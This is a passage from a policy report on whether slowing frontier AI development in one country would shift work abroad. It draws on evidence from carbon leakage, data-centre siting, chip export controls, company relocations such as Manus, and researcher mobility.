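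Comparisons between countries also suggest some leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr, cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, found that countries that accepted emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol later imported about 8% more embodied carbon (the emissions from making the imported goods) from countries that had not.

Chen and colleagues pooled the better-designed measurements from schemes in several parts of the world. They found a clear effect on where companies invest, but no statistically significant effect on trade in goods or on emissions transferred within companies. Each of these averages comes from only three or four studies, but the pattern fits the European evidence that existing factories mostly stay put while some new ones go elsewhere.

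### Why measured leakage is low

One likely reason is that governments protected the industries they expected to move abroad. During the years that Colmer and colleagues studied, manufacturers generally got their permits free. Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tonnes a year, receives 100,000 free permits, and can sell any it doesn't use for €20 each. If it cuts 10,000 tonnes, it earns €200,000. Moving abroad wouldn't save it any carbon costs, because the free permits already cover its emissions. If closing the factory also meant losing the permits, moving would cost it €2 million a year. In principle, free permits can therefore prevent leakage without removing the incentive to reduce emissions.

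In practice, free permits may have weakened the incentive to cut emissions. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti note that cement and steelmakers, which got free permits for four-fifths of their emissions, have barely cut those emissions since 2005, while the power sector has halved its own. An industry that hardly cuts emissions at home has little to leak, so its low leakage estimate is weak evidence about what would happen if it had to make deep cuts.

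Protection is probably not the whole explanation, though. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti concluded that the investment at risk was too small to justify such generous compensation on its own. If they are right, many of the firms would have stayed without compensation.

The carbon price was also low during the period covered by the study of multinationals, staying between zero and €30 per tonne and usually in the lower part of that range. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues use a simple model to show why this matters. In the model, a company facing a low price shifts a little production abroad and does nothing else. At a higher price, developing cleaner methods becomes worthwhile, and if the company also uses them at its foreign sites, its emissions fall there too. At a very high price, so little production remains at home that the company has less reason to invest in cleaner methods, and leakage turns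 positive again. Results from a price of €10 or €20 are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at €200.

Some evidence suggests that leakage grew as the scheme became stricter. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* examined foreign investment by multinationals in the scheme between 2013 and 2020. Unlike most studies of the earlier years, it found that investment and emissions leaked to countries with weaker environmental rules.

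Finally, most of the European studies could not have detected leakage through the energy market. If Europe burns less coal and the world price falls, regulated and unregulated French firms face the same cheaper coal, so comparing them would not reveal this leakage. The extra coal might be burned in India or Vietnam, by companies that appear in none of the data. Much of the leakage in the models' forecasts comes through this route, so a forecast of 14% and a measurement near zero could both be right.

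### Activities that are easier to move

Economists began testing the pollution haven hypothesis before carbon pricing existed, and over decades they mostly found small effects. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, offered an explanation based on American imports. The industries that spend most on controlling pollution tend to be the hardest to move, because their products are expensive to ship, their plants are expensive to build, or they benefit from being near other firms in the same industry. Imports responded more to pollution costs in industries that could move easily, but an average across all industries hides this difference.

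Research on the European scheme fits this explanation. A study of German multinationals found no increase in foreign investment for the vast majority of them, although German industry has warned about carbon leakage for years. Nicolas Koch, one of the researchers, told Clean Energy Wire that the effect was particularly small in energy-intensive sectors, where high capital costs usually make relocation expensive. The firms that invested more abroad were mostly in less capital-intensive industries.

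Even a weak policy can cause leakage when companies can move easily. Chen and colleagues describe trial schemes in several Chinese regions where the carbon price averaged only about $5 per tonne. Within three or four years, companies had shifted investment to places outside the schemes, including other parts of China, and some had transferred emissions to sister firms that were not covered. Moving to another province is easy because a company keeps its language, its legal system and most of its customers.

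Electricity is even easier to replace, because its units are interchangeable and power lines already cross state borders. When a group of northeastern American states put a price on carbon from power stations, suppliers there bought more electricity from gas plants in neighbouring states. Chen and colleagues cite a modelled estimate of 45% leakage from California's scheme. The measured effects vary so widely that their average is not statistically significant, but most are in the direction that models predict.

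Bank lending provides a test of leakage outside environmental policy. British regulators used to set a separate capital requirement for each bank, meaning the amount of its own funds it had to hold against its loans, and they changed these requirements over time. The requirements applied to British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' branches in Britain, which answered to regulators in their home countries. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, found that when requirements rose, the regulated banks lent less and the branches lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction.

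The branches were already in Britain, with staff, money and customers, so no bank had to leave. A borrower who couldn't get a loan from one bank could ask another. A modest change in the rules produced leakage of a third, well above the average forecast of 14% for carbon.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so the leakage rate L is enough to work out how much of a cut's benefit remains. Some AI risks may add up in a similar way. If each powerful system in use carries its own small chance of an accident, fewer systems mean less risk.

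Other risks may depend on when someone first builds a system with a particular dangerous ability. Suppose the leading developer at home would reach that point in month 24, and a slowdown delays it by 12 months. The slowdown also helps a rival abroad get there one month sooner. Measured in months of progress, L is one-twelfth, or 8%. The table gives the result for rivals that start different distances behind.

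| Rival's original distance behind | First arrival without the slowdown | First arrival with the slowdown | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Month 24 (leader) | Month 25 (rival) | 1 month |
| 6 months | Month 24 (leader) | Month 29 (rival) | 5 months |
| 20 months | Month 24 (leader) | Month 36 (leader) | 12 months |

For carbon, an L of 8% would preserve 92% of the benefit in every row, but here the world gains between one and twelve months, depending on the row. Leakage accounts for only one month of the shortfall in the first two rows, and the rest arises because the rival was already close behind. A low leakage rate would therefore be less reassuring for AI than for carbon, unless the country that slows down has a long lead. The numbers are invented, and the table does not account for whether the rival would be more or less careful than the leader.

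AI also differs from heavy industry because a rival can copy an idea or a model far more easily than it can build a steelworks. A slowdown leaves less to copy, but a departing employee can quickly take years of work abroad. Carbon pricing offers little evidence on either effect. Chen and colleagues found that companies under the schemes in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also cut emissions at sites the schemes did not cover, which suggests that better methods spread within a company. None of the measurements they reviewed covered the spread of clean technology between countries.

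Averages are also less useful for AI because there are so few frontier developers. The carbon studies average over hundreds of firms, so one company's decision hardly affects the result. Suppose four companies each do 25 units of AI development at home, and a new rule makes each cut that by a fifth. If all four stay, development at home falls by 20 units and none of it moves abroad. If one moves all its work abroad and the other three obey the rule, development at home falls by 40 units and 25 of them reappear elsewhere. One company's decision therefore raises L from zero to 63%, and an average from French factories can't predict that decision.

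For these reasons, the carbon estimates, including the 14% figure, are not reliable forecasts for AI, but some of the more general findings should still apply. Group size probably matters even more for AI, because so few countries can build frontier systems. If one of them joins a slowdown, that could remove most of the places the work could move to, much as China's participation does in the carbon models. Adding a dozen countries with no frontier developers would make much less difference, unless they could host developers from elsewhere.

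The French imports and the British bank loans also suggest that leakage can be substantial even if no company leaves. A government that watched only for AI companies closing their offices could miss most of the leakage. It would also need to know where companies locate their next projects, and which developers gain the customers and investment that regulated ones lose.

Europe's experience also gives reason not to predict the effects of a strict AI rule from those of a mild one. Carbon leakage was hard to find while permits were cheap and often free, and several studies detected it only later. A government also could not easily protect AI companies the way Europe protected its factories, by giving them free permits. A steelworks with free permits still gains by emitting less, because it can sell the permits it doesn't use. An AI company exempted from a pause has no such reason to slow down.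 To keep it from leaving, the government would have to compensate it in some other way.

How much frontier AI would leak also depends on whether it is more like cement or bank lending, and it has features of both. Customers can switch to a foreign chatbot much as borrowers switch banks, but training a frontier model takes expensive data centers and a lot of electricity, which ought to make it slow to move.

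## Can the computing behind frontier AI move?

Companies rarely move an AI data centre once it is running, but they can build the next one in another country, and their researchers can use it remotely. How much computing a slowdown pushes abroad therefore depends on how long investors expect the slowdown to last, whether its rules apply to data centres or to companies, and who controls the supply of chips.

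### What a frontier training run needs

A frontier training run uses a huge number of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts of power (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026). Developers are now planning sites that would use several gigawatts each. A typical nuclear power station produces one gigawatt.

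The chips are the easiest part to put elsewhere. Chips and other computer equipment make up about 80% of the cost of building a data centre, and their price is similar around the world. Electricity is harder because few grids have hundreds of megawatts to spare. A site also needs large transformers, which take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Some developers install gas turbines on site instead of waiting for the grid. This can save a year or more, but the power costs more, and buyers of large turbines now wait two or three years as well.

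Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major operator typically needs 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians that leave out early planning, and the fastest projects take much less time. The first phase at Abilene, for example, took 13 months. Even at that pace, a ninety-day wait between models would end long before anyone could build a site to escape it. Only a slowdown that investors expect to last for years gives them a reason to build elsewhere.

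They also modelled what makes a location attractive, using a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. The table shows how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

| Setback | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers | $172 million |
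| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

A one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries in the model, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A slowdown that held up construction could therefore push many new data centres abroad.

A rule that restricts only the training of new models would instead affect a site's value by reducing its revenue. In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value. If losses work the same way, a rule that cost American sites 2% of their revenue would lower their value by about 3.4%, roughly doubling the UAE's current advantage over the United States. The loss might be smaller, because owners could use the same chips to serve customers. The model also ranks the UAE first even though most companies still build in America, so it must leave out much of what they care about. For example, its baseline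 excludes the recent war between the United States and Iran.

### Where the computing is

In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The older figures count known clusters and the newer ones follow chips through customs records, so the small drop in the American share doesn't mean that computing has moved away. The United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

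The Chinese share is the least certain of these numbers. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the counts of Chinese clusters as lower bounds because little information about them is public. But China also appears to be far behind in the largest sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that only three of the 60 largest AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 were in China.

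*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the concentration of AI computing in America to the dominance of large American companies. Britain, Germany and Japan, once important in supercomputing, now have only a marginal share of AI clusters. American companies also find it convenient to build at home, especially in states such as Texas that approve projects quickly and let companies generate their own power.

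### Why old sites stay and new ones can go

Few rules would be burdensome enough to justify moving a company's AI chips abroad. The company could unplug the chips and ship them, but it would have to leave behind the building, the transformers and the grid connection, and find an empty site with enough power at the other end. A 100-megawatt site with recent chips brings in nearly $200 million a month, so three months offline would cost almost $600 million in sales. The move would also use up part of the chips' short working life, since owners replace them after three to six years.

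The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continues, the capacity running today will make up only about 30% of the total in a year and 9% in two years. A country could therefore keep every data centre it has and still lose most of its share within a few years if new ones were built elsewhere.

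The next year or two of growth is harder to move than these percentages suggest, because companies have already started building many of the sites. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so an owner can redirect them fairly late, but only to another building that has power. A slowdown would mostly affect sites that companies have not started building.

### Do data centres flee climate rules?

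The closest research on this question concerns carbon pricing. In *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*, a study for the German Environment Agency, Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025) asked whether Europe's carbon price might drive AI computing out of Europe. They drew on company reports, earlier research and expert interviews. They looked separately at companies sending work to existing data centres abroad and at companies building new ones there.

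They estimated that AI used 43 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, half for training models and half for running them. They then assumed that 60% of the training and 40% of the running could move to another country, or 21.5 terawatt-hours in total. But the experts said that AI chips everywhere were already busy at least 80% of the time, so data centres abroad had room for only 20% of the total, or 8.6 terawatt-hours. The limit was the shortage of free chips rather than any difficulty in sending the work abroad, and they expected this to remain true in 2028.

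For new data centres, Schmid and colleagues concluded that carbon pricing was unlikely to cause much leakage, since AI companies care more about expanding quickly and can pass higher costs on to customers. Rising carbon prices between 2018 and 2021 added at most about €220 million to the €2 billion that German data centres spent on electricity in 2022. The same electricity would have cost €750 million at American prices. Electricity makes up no more than a third of a data centre's total costs, so the rise in carbon prices accounted for less than 4% of the total. One expert told the researchers that even the European energy crisis of 2022–23 had not led to major moves out of Europe by operators that rent out data-centre space.

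This conclusion is based on economic reasoning and rough calculations, because nobody had yet measured whether data centres move to avoid carbon prices. The study acknowledges that its 60% and 40% figures are guesses. It also assumes that AI computing is distributed around the world like other data-centre work, with 42% in the United States and 16% in the European Union. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European share of high-performance AI compute below 5%. If they are right, Europe had much less AI computing to lose than the German study assumes.

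Like the evidence from European factories, the finding is a poor guide to a strict AI slowdown. If a country banned only training, for example, training could still move abroad despite the shortage of free chips. Suppose a company has 80 units of computing at home and 20 abroad, and uses half of each for training. When the ban starts, it could move its 10 units of foreign customer work to the idle chips at home and use all 20 units abroad for training. Training would fall by 40 units at home and rise by 10 abroad, so L would be 25%, even though the company obtained no extra chips. Most customers wouldn't notice the move. A conversation over the internet can still feel natural with a delay of 300 milliseconds, and Schmid and colleagues cite a 27,000-kilometre connection that stayed within that limit. Laws that keep medical and other personal data inside a country would prevent some of these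 swaps.

Foreign computing available for this is limited, though. If the United States has 72% of the compute sold since 2022 and China has 10%, all other countries together have about 18%, and they may not have a single site large enough for the biggest training runs.

### Singapore and Johor

The best-known case of data centres crossing a border began in 2019, when Singapore stopped allowing new ones because they used so much energy. At the end of 2021 it had about 70 data centres with a combined capacity of just over one gigawatt, according to Data Centre Magazine (2022). The government lifted the pause in January 2022 but said it would be more selective.

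Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had almost no data centres when the pause began. *Can the data centre goldrush go green?*, an article by the law firm Mallesons, puts its operating capacity at 10 megawatts in about 2020. In the first half of 2026, Johor had 1,110 megawatts running and another 602 under construction, according to figures from the property company Cushman & Wakefield reported in 虎嗅网's *再过半年，东南亚最大的机房群就不在新加坡了* (2026). By the same company's count, Singapore still had slightly more than one gigawatt, though other estimates run to nearly two. So the existing data centres stayed in Singapore, and much of the growth went to Johor.

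The pause almost certainly helped, but some of these data centres would have gone to Johor anyway. The credit-rating agency Moody's said that Malaysia had benefited directly from the pause, as The Star's *Moody's Ratings* (2024) reports. But according to EdgeProp's *New data centre demand has not stopped*, the boom gained pace only at the end of 2022. That was almost a year after the pause ended, when ChatGPT was about to increase demand for AI computing worldwide. Land in Johor costs between a twentieth and a fiftieth of what it costs in Singapore, and electricity about half as much. DC Byte (2025), a market research company, also cites tax incentives and simpler rules.

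Singapore's limits continued after the pause, however. EdgeProp reports a later quota of only 60 megawatts a year. In August 2026 the government gave four operators 50 megawatts each, according to AsiaOne's *4 data centre operators chosen to expand at Jurong Island* (2026). Companies that expected rationing to continue had good reason to build in Johor after 2022.

Dividing Johor's growth by Singapore's loss would also exaggerate leakage, because nobody knows how much Singapore would have built without the restrictions. Johor added about 1,100 megawatts. If all of that would otherwise have been built in Singapore, the small island would have roughly doubled its capacity despite being short of land and power.

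Johor was unusually convenient for operators leaving Singapore. The centres of Singapore and Johor Bahru are only about 30 kilometres apart, so an operator could keep its customers and many of its staff, much like the companies that moved investment between Chinese provinces to avoid carbon prices. A frontier developer leaving the United States would probably find nowhere so close, except perhaps Canada.

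Limited power supply and local opposition can also restrict how much computing a host can take. The power company in Johor, Malaysia, had approved projects totalling 8.3 gigawatts, but the data centres were using only 1.054 gigawatts, and large transformers took 29 to 48 months to arrive. Hsiao (2026), in *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*, reports a forecast that data centres could account for about 40% of the state's electricity demand by 2035. Residents have begun to object, and AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes the protests at one Johor complex as the country's first of their kind.

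### Using chips in another country

Chinese AI companies have a different reason to use computing abroad. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can try to rent them in a country that is allowed to have them. Its engineers stay in China, send their code and data to the foreign data centre, and retrieve the finished model.

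Little solid public evidence exists on how often this happens. The newsletter article *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) reports that some Chinese companies use computing power without taking delivery of a chip, but it doesn't establish how much they use. Several companies with Chinese roots have built large data centres in Johor, Malaysia, including DayOne, which the Chinese operator GDS spun off. These companies have the means to host Chinese developers, but that doesn't establish who trains models there, and American cloud companies have also invested heavily in Malaysia.

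Still, using chips in another country is technically straightforward. Training doesn't need an instant response, so the chips can be thousands of kilometres from the people using them. Moving very large datasets can be slow and expensive, and the law may bar some data from leaving the country, but a company can often prepare the data once and reuse it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cautions that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, since many clusters are available through the cloud.

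Whether a developer could avoid a national slowdown by using computing abroad depends on how the law is written. If American law banned large training runs in American data centres, a developer in San Francisco could rent computing in Malaysia without moving its headquarters or staff. If the law instead applied to the developer wherever it trained its models, the company would have to move itself, or at least pass the project to somebody outside the law's reach, to avoid the ban.

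What a country's companies do can differ greatly from what happens on its soil. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the two across the AI supply chain, from materials to finished models. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine of the positions it records, but production on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither company headquarters nor production on a country's territory gives its government control by itself.

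A US law that bound the companies that own data centres could cover many of the sites American developers might rent abroad, although the host governments might resist. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their computing from American cloud companies.

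A government can also regulate AI systems based on where people use them rather than where developers train them. The European Union's AI Act does this, so Schmid and colleagues don't expect it to cause any data centres to move.

### The Gulf projects

Several of the largest planned additions to computing capacity outside the United States and China are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the American government announced AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report by the American think tank CNAS, the UAE partnership includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and allows for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and the Saudi partnership includes more than $80 billion in cross-border investment.

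The chip allowance may limit the Abu Dhabi campus more than electricity does. At Abilene, 100,000 chips used a little over 200 megawatts. If the campus devoted all five gigawatts to similar chips, it would need about 2.5 million of them, or five years of the full national allowance. With newer chips that use more power, it would reach five gigawatts sooner.

When CNAS published its report in July 2025, the governments had not yet settled the details of the deals, including the security measures. CNAS wanted safeguards that would stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in AI compute and keep China from using their chips. To prevent leakage from an American slowdown, an export licence would also have to limit the training that American or other developers could do at the site, because a data centre that is secure against theft can still host a training run that American law forbids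 at home.

Gulf governments can offer speed because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. War has made the offer less attractive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of insurance against war damage rose nineteen-fold after the fighting with Iran began, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. Iran's military has also publicly threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in the UAE. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a long war would drop the UAE from first place to sixth, about 8% behind the United States.

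### Who decides where the chips go

Frontier data centres depend on chips from very few suppliers. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. China is trying to build its own supply, but Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

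This gives the United States and a few allies unusual power over leakage. The American government can refuse an export licence for AI chips, whereas in carbon markets nobody can stop the oil that one country saves from reaching another. In January 2025 it issued a rule capping exports of AI computing to most countries, though it has since rescinded that rule.

The United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. If it had bought a tenth less and suppliers had sold those chips abroad, the amount going to all other countries combined would have risen by about 35%. A modest American slowdown could therefore greatly speed up construction elsewhere, unless the government restricted exports or American companies kept buying chips to serve their customers.

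Export controls don't keep all restricted chips out of China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The smuggled chips matter a great deal to China, but the leading American companies buy far more.

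Countries that don't control the chip supply have much less say over where chips go. If Britain slowed its AI development, it could not stop Nvidia from selling buyers in France or the Gulf the chips that British companies no longer wanted. But Britain has so little of the world's AI computing that this would free up few chips.

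## Do AI companies and researchers leave when rules tighten?

A company can change its headquarters much faster than it can build a data centre, but AI companies have threatened to leave over new rules far more often than they have left. In many reported departures, the company only kept a product out of one market while it continued developing it in another. The leakage rate, L, rises only when the development itself moves. The best-documented recent relocation is that of Manus, a Chinese start-up that is now hiring in Beijing again.

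### Threats in California and Europe

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, and their staff could move to Texas without visas. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that leaving would not help them, because the bill covered any company doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested.

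A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic supported it. OpenAI had asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, but OpenAI and Meta spoke well of the law after he signed it. It took effect in January 2026. The big developers published their frameworks, and none of the four moved its headquarters out of the state because of the law. This is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a slowdown, since most of these companies were already publishing similar documents voluntarily and the law added little burden.

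The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's conversion to a more conventional business. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The state's attorney general let the conversion go ahead the next month, and OpenAI stayed.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the threat as an example of how companies resist oversight. Altman said within days that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich.

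The act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission offered developers a voluntary code of practice they could sign to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the act. The original signatories included no leading Chinese developer. Meta stayed in Europe after refusing the code, and it still has to obey the act itself.

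These threats are easy to make, and they may influence governments even if nobody intends to carry them out. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, although his main stated objection was that the bill targeted large models regardless of how people used them. A government that weakens a rule because it fears departures gets a smaller slowdown at home, but this isn't leakage because the work hasn't moved abroad.

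### Products that companies withheld

Companies have more often kept a product out of a market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study the politics of AI regulation, note that Meta and Apple have kept their newest AI models out of Europe, or released them there late, saying the law was unclear. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer the European Union its upcoming models that handle both text and images. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features the same summer and brought them to European iPhones the following spring.

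Neither case is much evidence about the effects of the AI Act. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta's main difficulty was with data protection law, which limits how it can train on Europeans' posts. Neither company stopped developing anything. Meta trained its models in the United States as planned. Europeans went without them for a time, but the amount of development stayed about the same everywhere.

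Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT shows how quickly customers react. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools that hide a user's location much more, which suggests that many had bypassed the ban.

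OpenAI complied and returned after four weeks with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Its customers had found other ways to get access within days, so a ban on using foreign models would probably be hard to enforce against individuals. Businesses are easier to police because they sign contracts and fear fines.

### What happened to investment

New companies may avoid a strict country even if established ones stay, as some new factories did under Europe's carbon price. One test is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States before and after. In the months after the law took effect, European technology firms got 17.6% fewer deals than expected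 from the US trend, and the average deal raised about 40% less.

These effects are large, but they may exaggerate Europe's loss, and they are not leakage rates. Suppose investors would have put 100 units into each region, and the law leads them to move 10 units from Europe to the United States. Europe then gets 90 and the United States 110, a gap of 20, although Europe has lost only 10. The comparison counts money twice if it moves to the other region, and it cannot distinguish that money from money investors decided not to spend. The study also covers only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly governments would enforce the law.

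Small developers seem to have suffered most. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that the law drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Google and Meta complied and kept selling. If AI rules work the same way, most of the companies that give up will be too small to build frontier AI.

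Abiri argues that regulated markets attract investment because clear rules reduce uncertainty. That may well be true of some rules, and Californian AI companies have continued to attract large investments since SB 53, which is consistent with his argument. But the argument doesn't fit the GDPR findings, and a rule that forbids a company to train its next model would be unlikely to reassure its investors.

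### Manus moves to Singapore and back

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing and became famous in early 2025. Soon after, the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million, and the US Treasury began asking questions because American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI. The company moved to Singapore almost immediately afterwards, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026).

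Manus replaced its Beijing-centred structure with a holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore. Of its 120 employees, it transferred 40 core engineers and laid off the rest, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025) reported at the time that the company called this an adjustment to improve efficiency.

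Even when a company's move is this well documented, L can be uncertain if it is measured by staff, because it depends on what happened to the 80 people who lost their jobs. If they had all left the industry, China would have lost 120 AI workers and Singapore would have gained 40, so L would be 33%. If they had all found similar jobs at other Chinese companies, China would have lost only 40, and L would be 100%.

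In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion and said the start-up would close its operations in China. The Chinese government had reportedly approved Manus's move to Singapore but objected to the sale. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it needed to investigate whether the deal broke export control law (Gong 2026, *The Double-edged Sword of China’s Export Control Application in Southeast Asia*). The authorities also barred the two co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April 2026 the government ordered the companies to undo the deal, even though Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and investors had been paid (Gordon 2026, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*).

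Meta did not fight the order. By June it had cut Manus staff off from its internal data, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus became independent again on 1 September. Five weeks later it announced raising more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) also relays a report that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a listing in Hong Kong in 2027 or later. 虎嗅网's *Manus完成超5亿美元融资，估值40亿美元，宣布重返北京大规模招聘* (2026) reports that the company advertised 17 jobs on the day of the announcement, all in Beijing, and is building a product for the Chinese market.

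Manus, which was never a frontier developer, built its agents largely on other companies' models, so it could move without finding a site for tens of thousands of chips. Gordon suggests that it wanted to escape American limits on investment, and perhaps to buy American chips. It probably wasn't trying to avoid Chinese safety rules. The case shows that a small AI company can move its core team within months when foreign money depends on the move, but that its home government can still act against it afterwards, particularly if the founders still travel home.

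China has since made leaving harder. New rules on investment abroad took effect in July 2026 (Lim and Loo, *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*, 2026). Since September, the authorities have been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if their violations of technology export rules endanger industrial or technological security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). In October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover a company that installs a restricted model abroad but not one that serves foreign customers over the internet (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Semafor reports that several other Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot AI, have considered giving up their offshore structures.

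The United States would find it harder to stop its citizens from travelling, but it does restrict some of their work abroad. In October 2022 it began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some American engineers stopped working for Chinese companies as a result. A similar rule could accompany a slowdown, though it would not bind foreign researchers after they left the country.

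### Where researchers go

Many AI researchers already move between countries. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), from the think tank MacroPolo, traced researchers with papers at a leading AI conference. Of the top fifth of researchers in 2022, 47% had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. In 2019, 59% had worked in the United States and 11% in China, so the American share was falling well before any slowdown.

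Chinese-born researchers working in America are the people most likely to take its expertise to China, its main rival. Most have stayed so far. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still doing research at one in 2025. In *The returnees*, Liu (2026) describes a growing number going back and links this to the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which showed that they could do important work at home. Even if most stay, enough could return to matter, and they may include some of the best.

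China's own policy could discourage others from returning. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the government had extended its travel limits on leading AI specialists to some of their spouses and children, who now need permission for even a short trip abroad. A researcher in San Francisco whose employer has paused might hesitate to take a job that is so difficult to leave. London or Toronto would be an easier choice, and the large American developers already have research offices in such places. They could move a project by giving it to staff there, without asking anyone to emigrate.

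American stem-cell research offers a closer parallel than carbon leakage, because a government restricted a field in which skilled people were the main resource. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Britain, Singapore and several other countries were more welcoming, and a few prominent scientists left, including Roger Pedersen, who moved from San Francisco to Cambridge, England. *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (Levine, 2006) found that stem-cell scientists were getting more job offers from abroad than other biologists, which doesn't establish how many moved.

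*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the policy's effect on research. It tracked which countries' scientists built on the field's founding papers, and compared this with the pattern in similar fields that the policy did not affect. American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The recovery came from researchers at elite universities, who could find other funding, and from Americans who worked with partners abroad.

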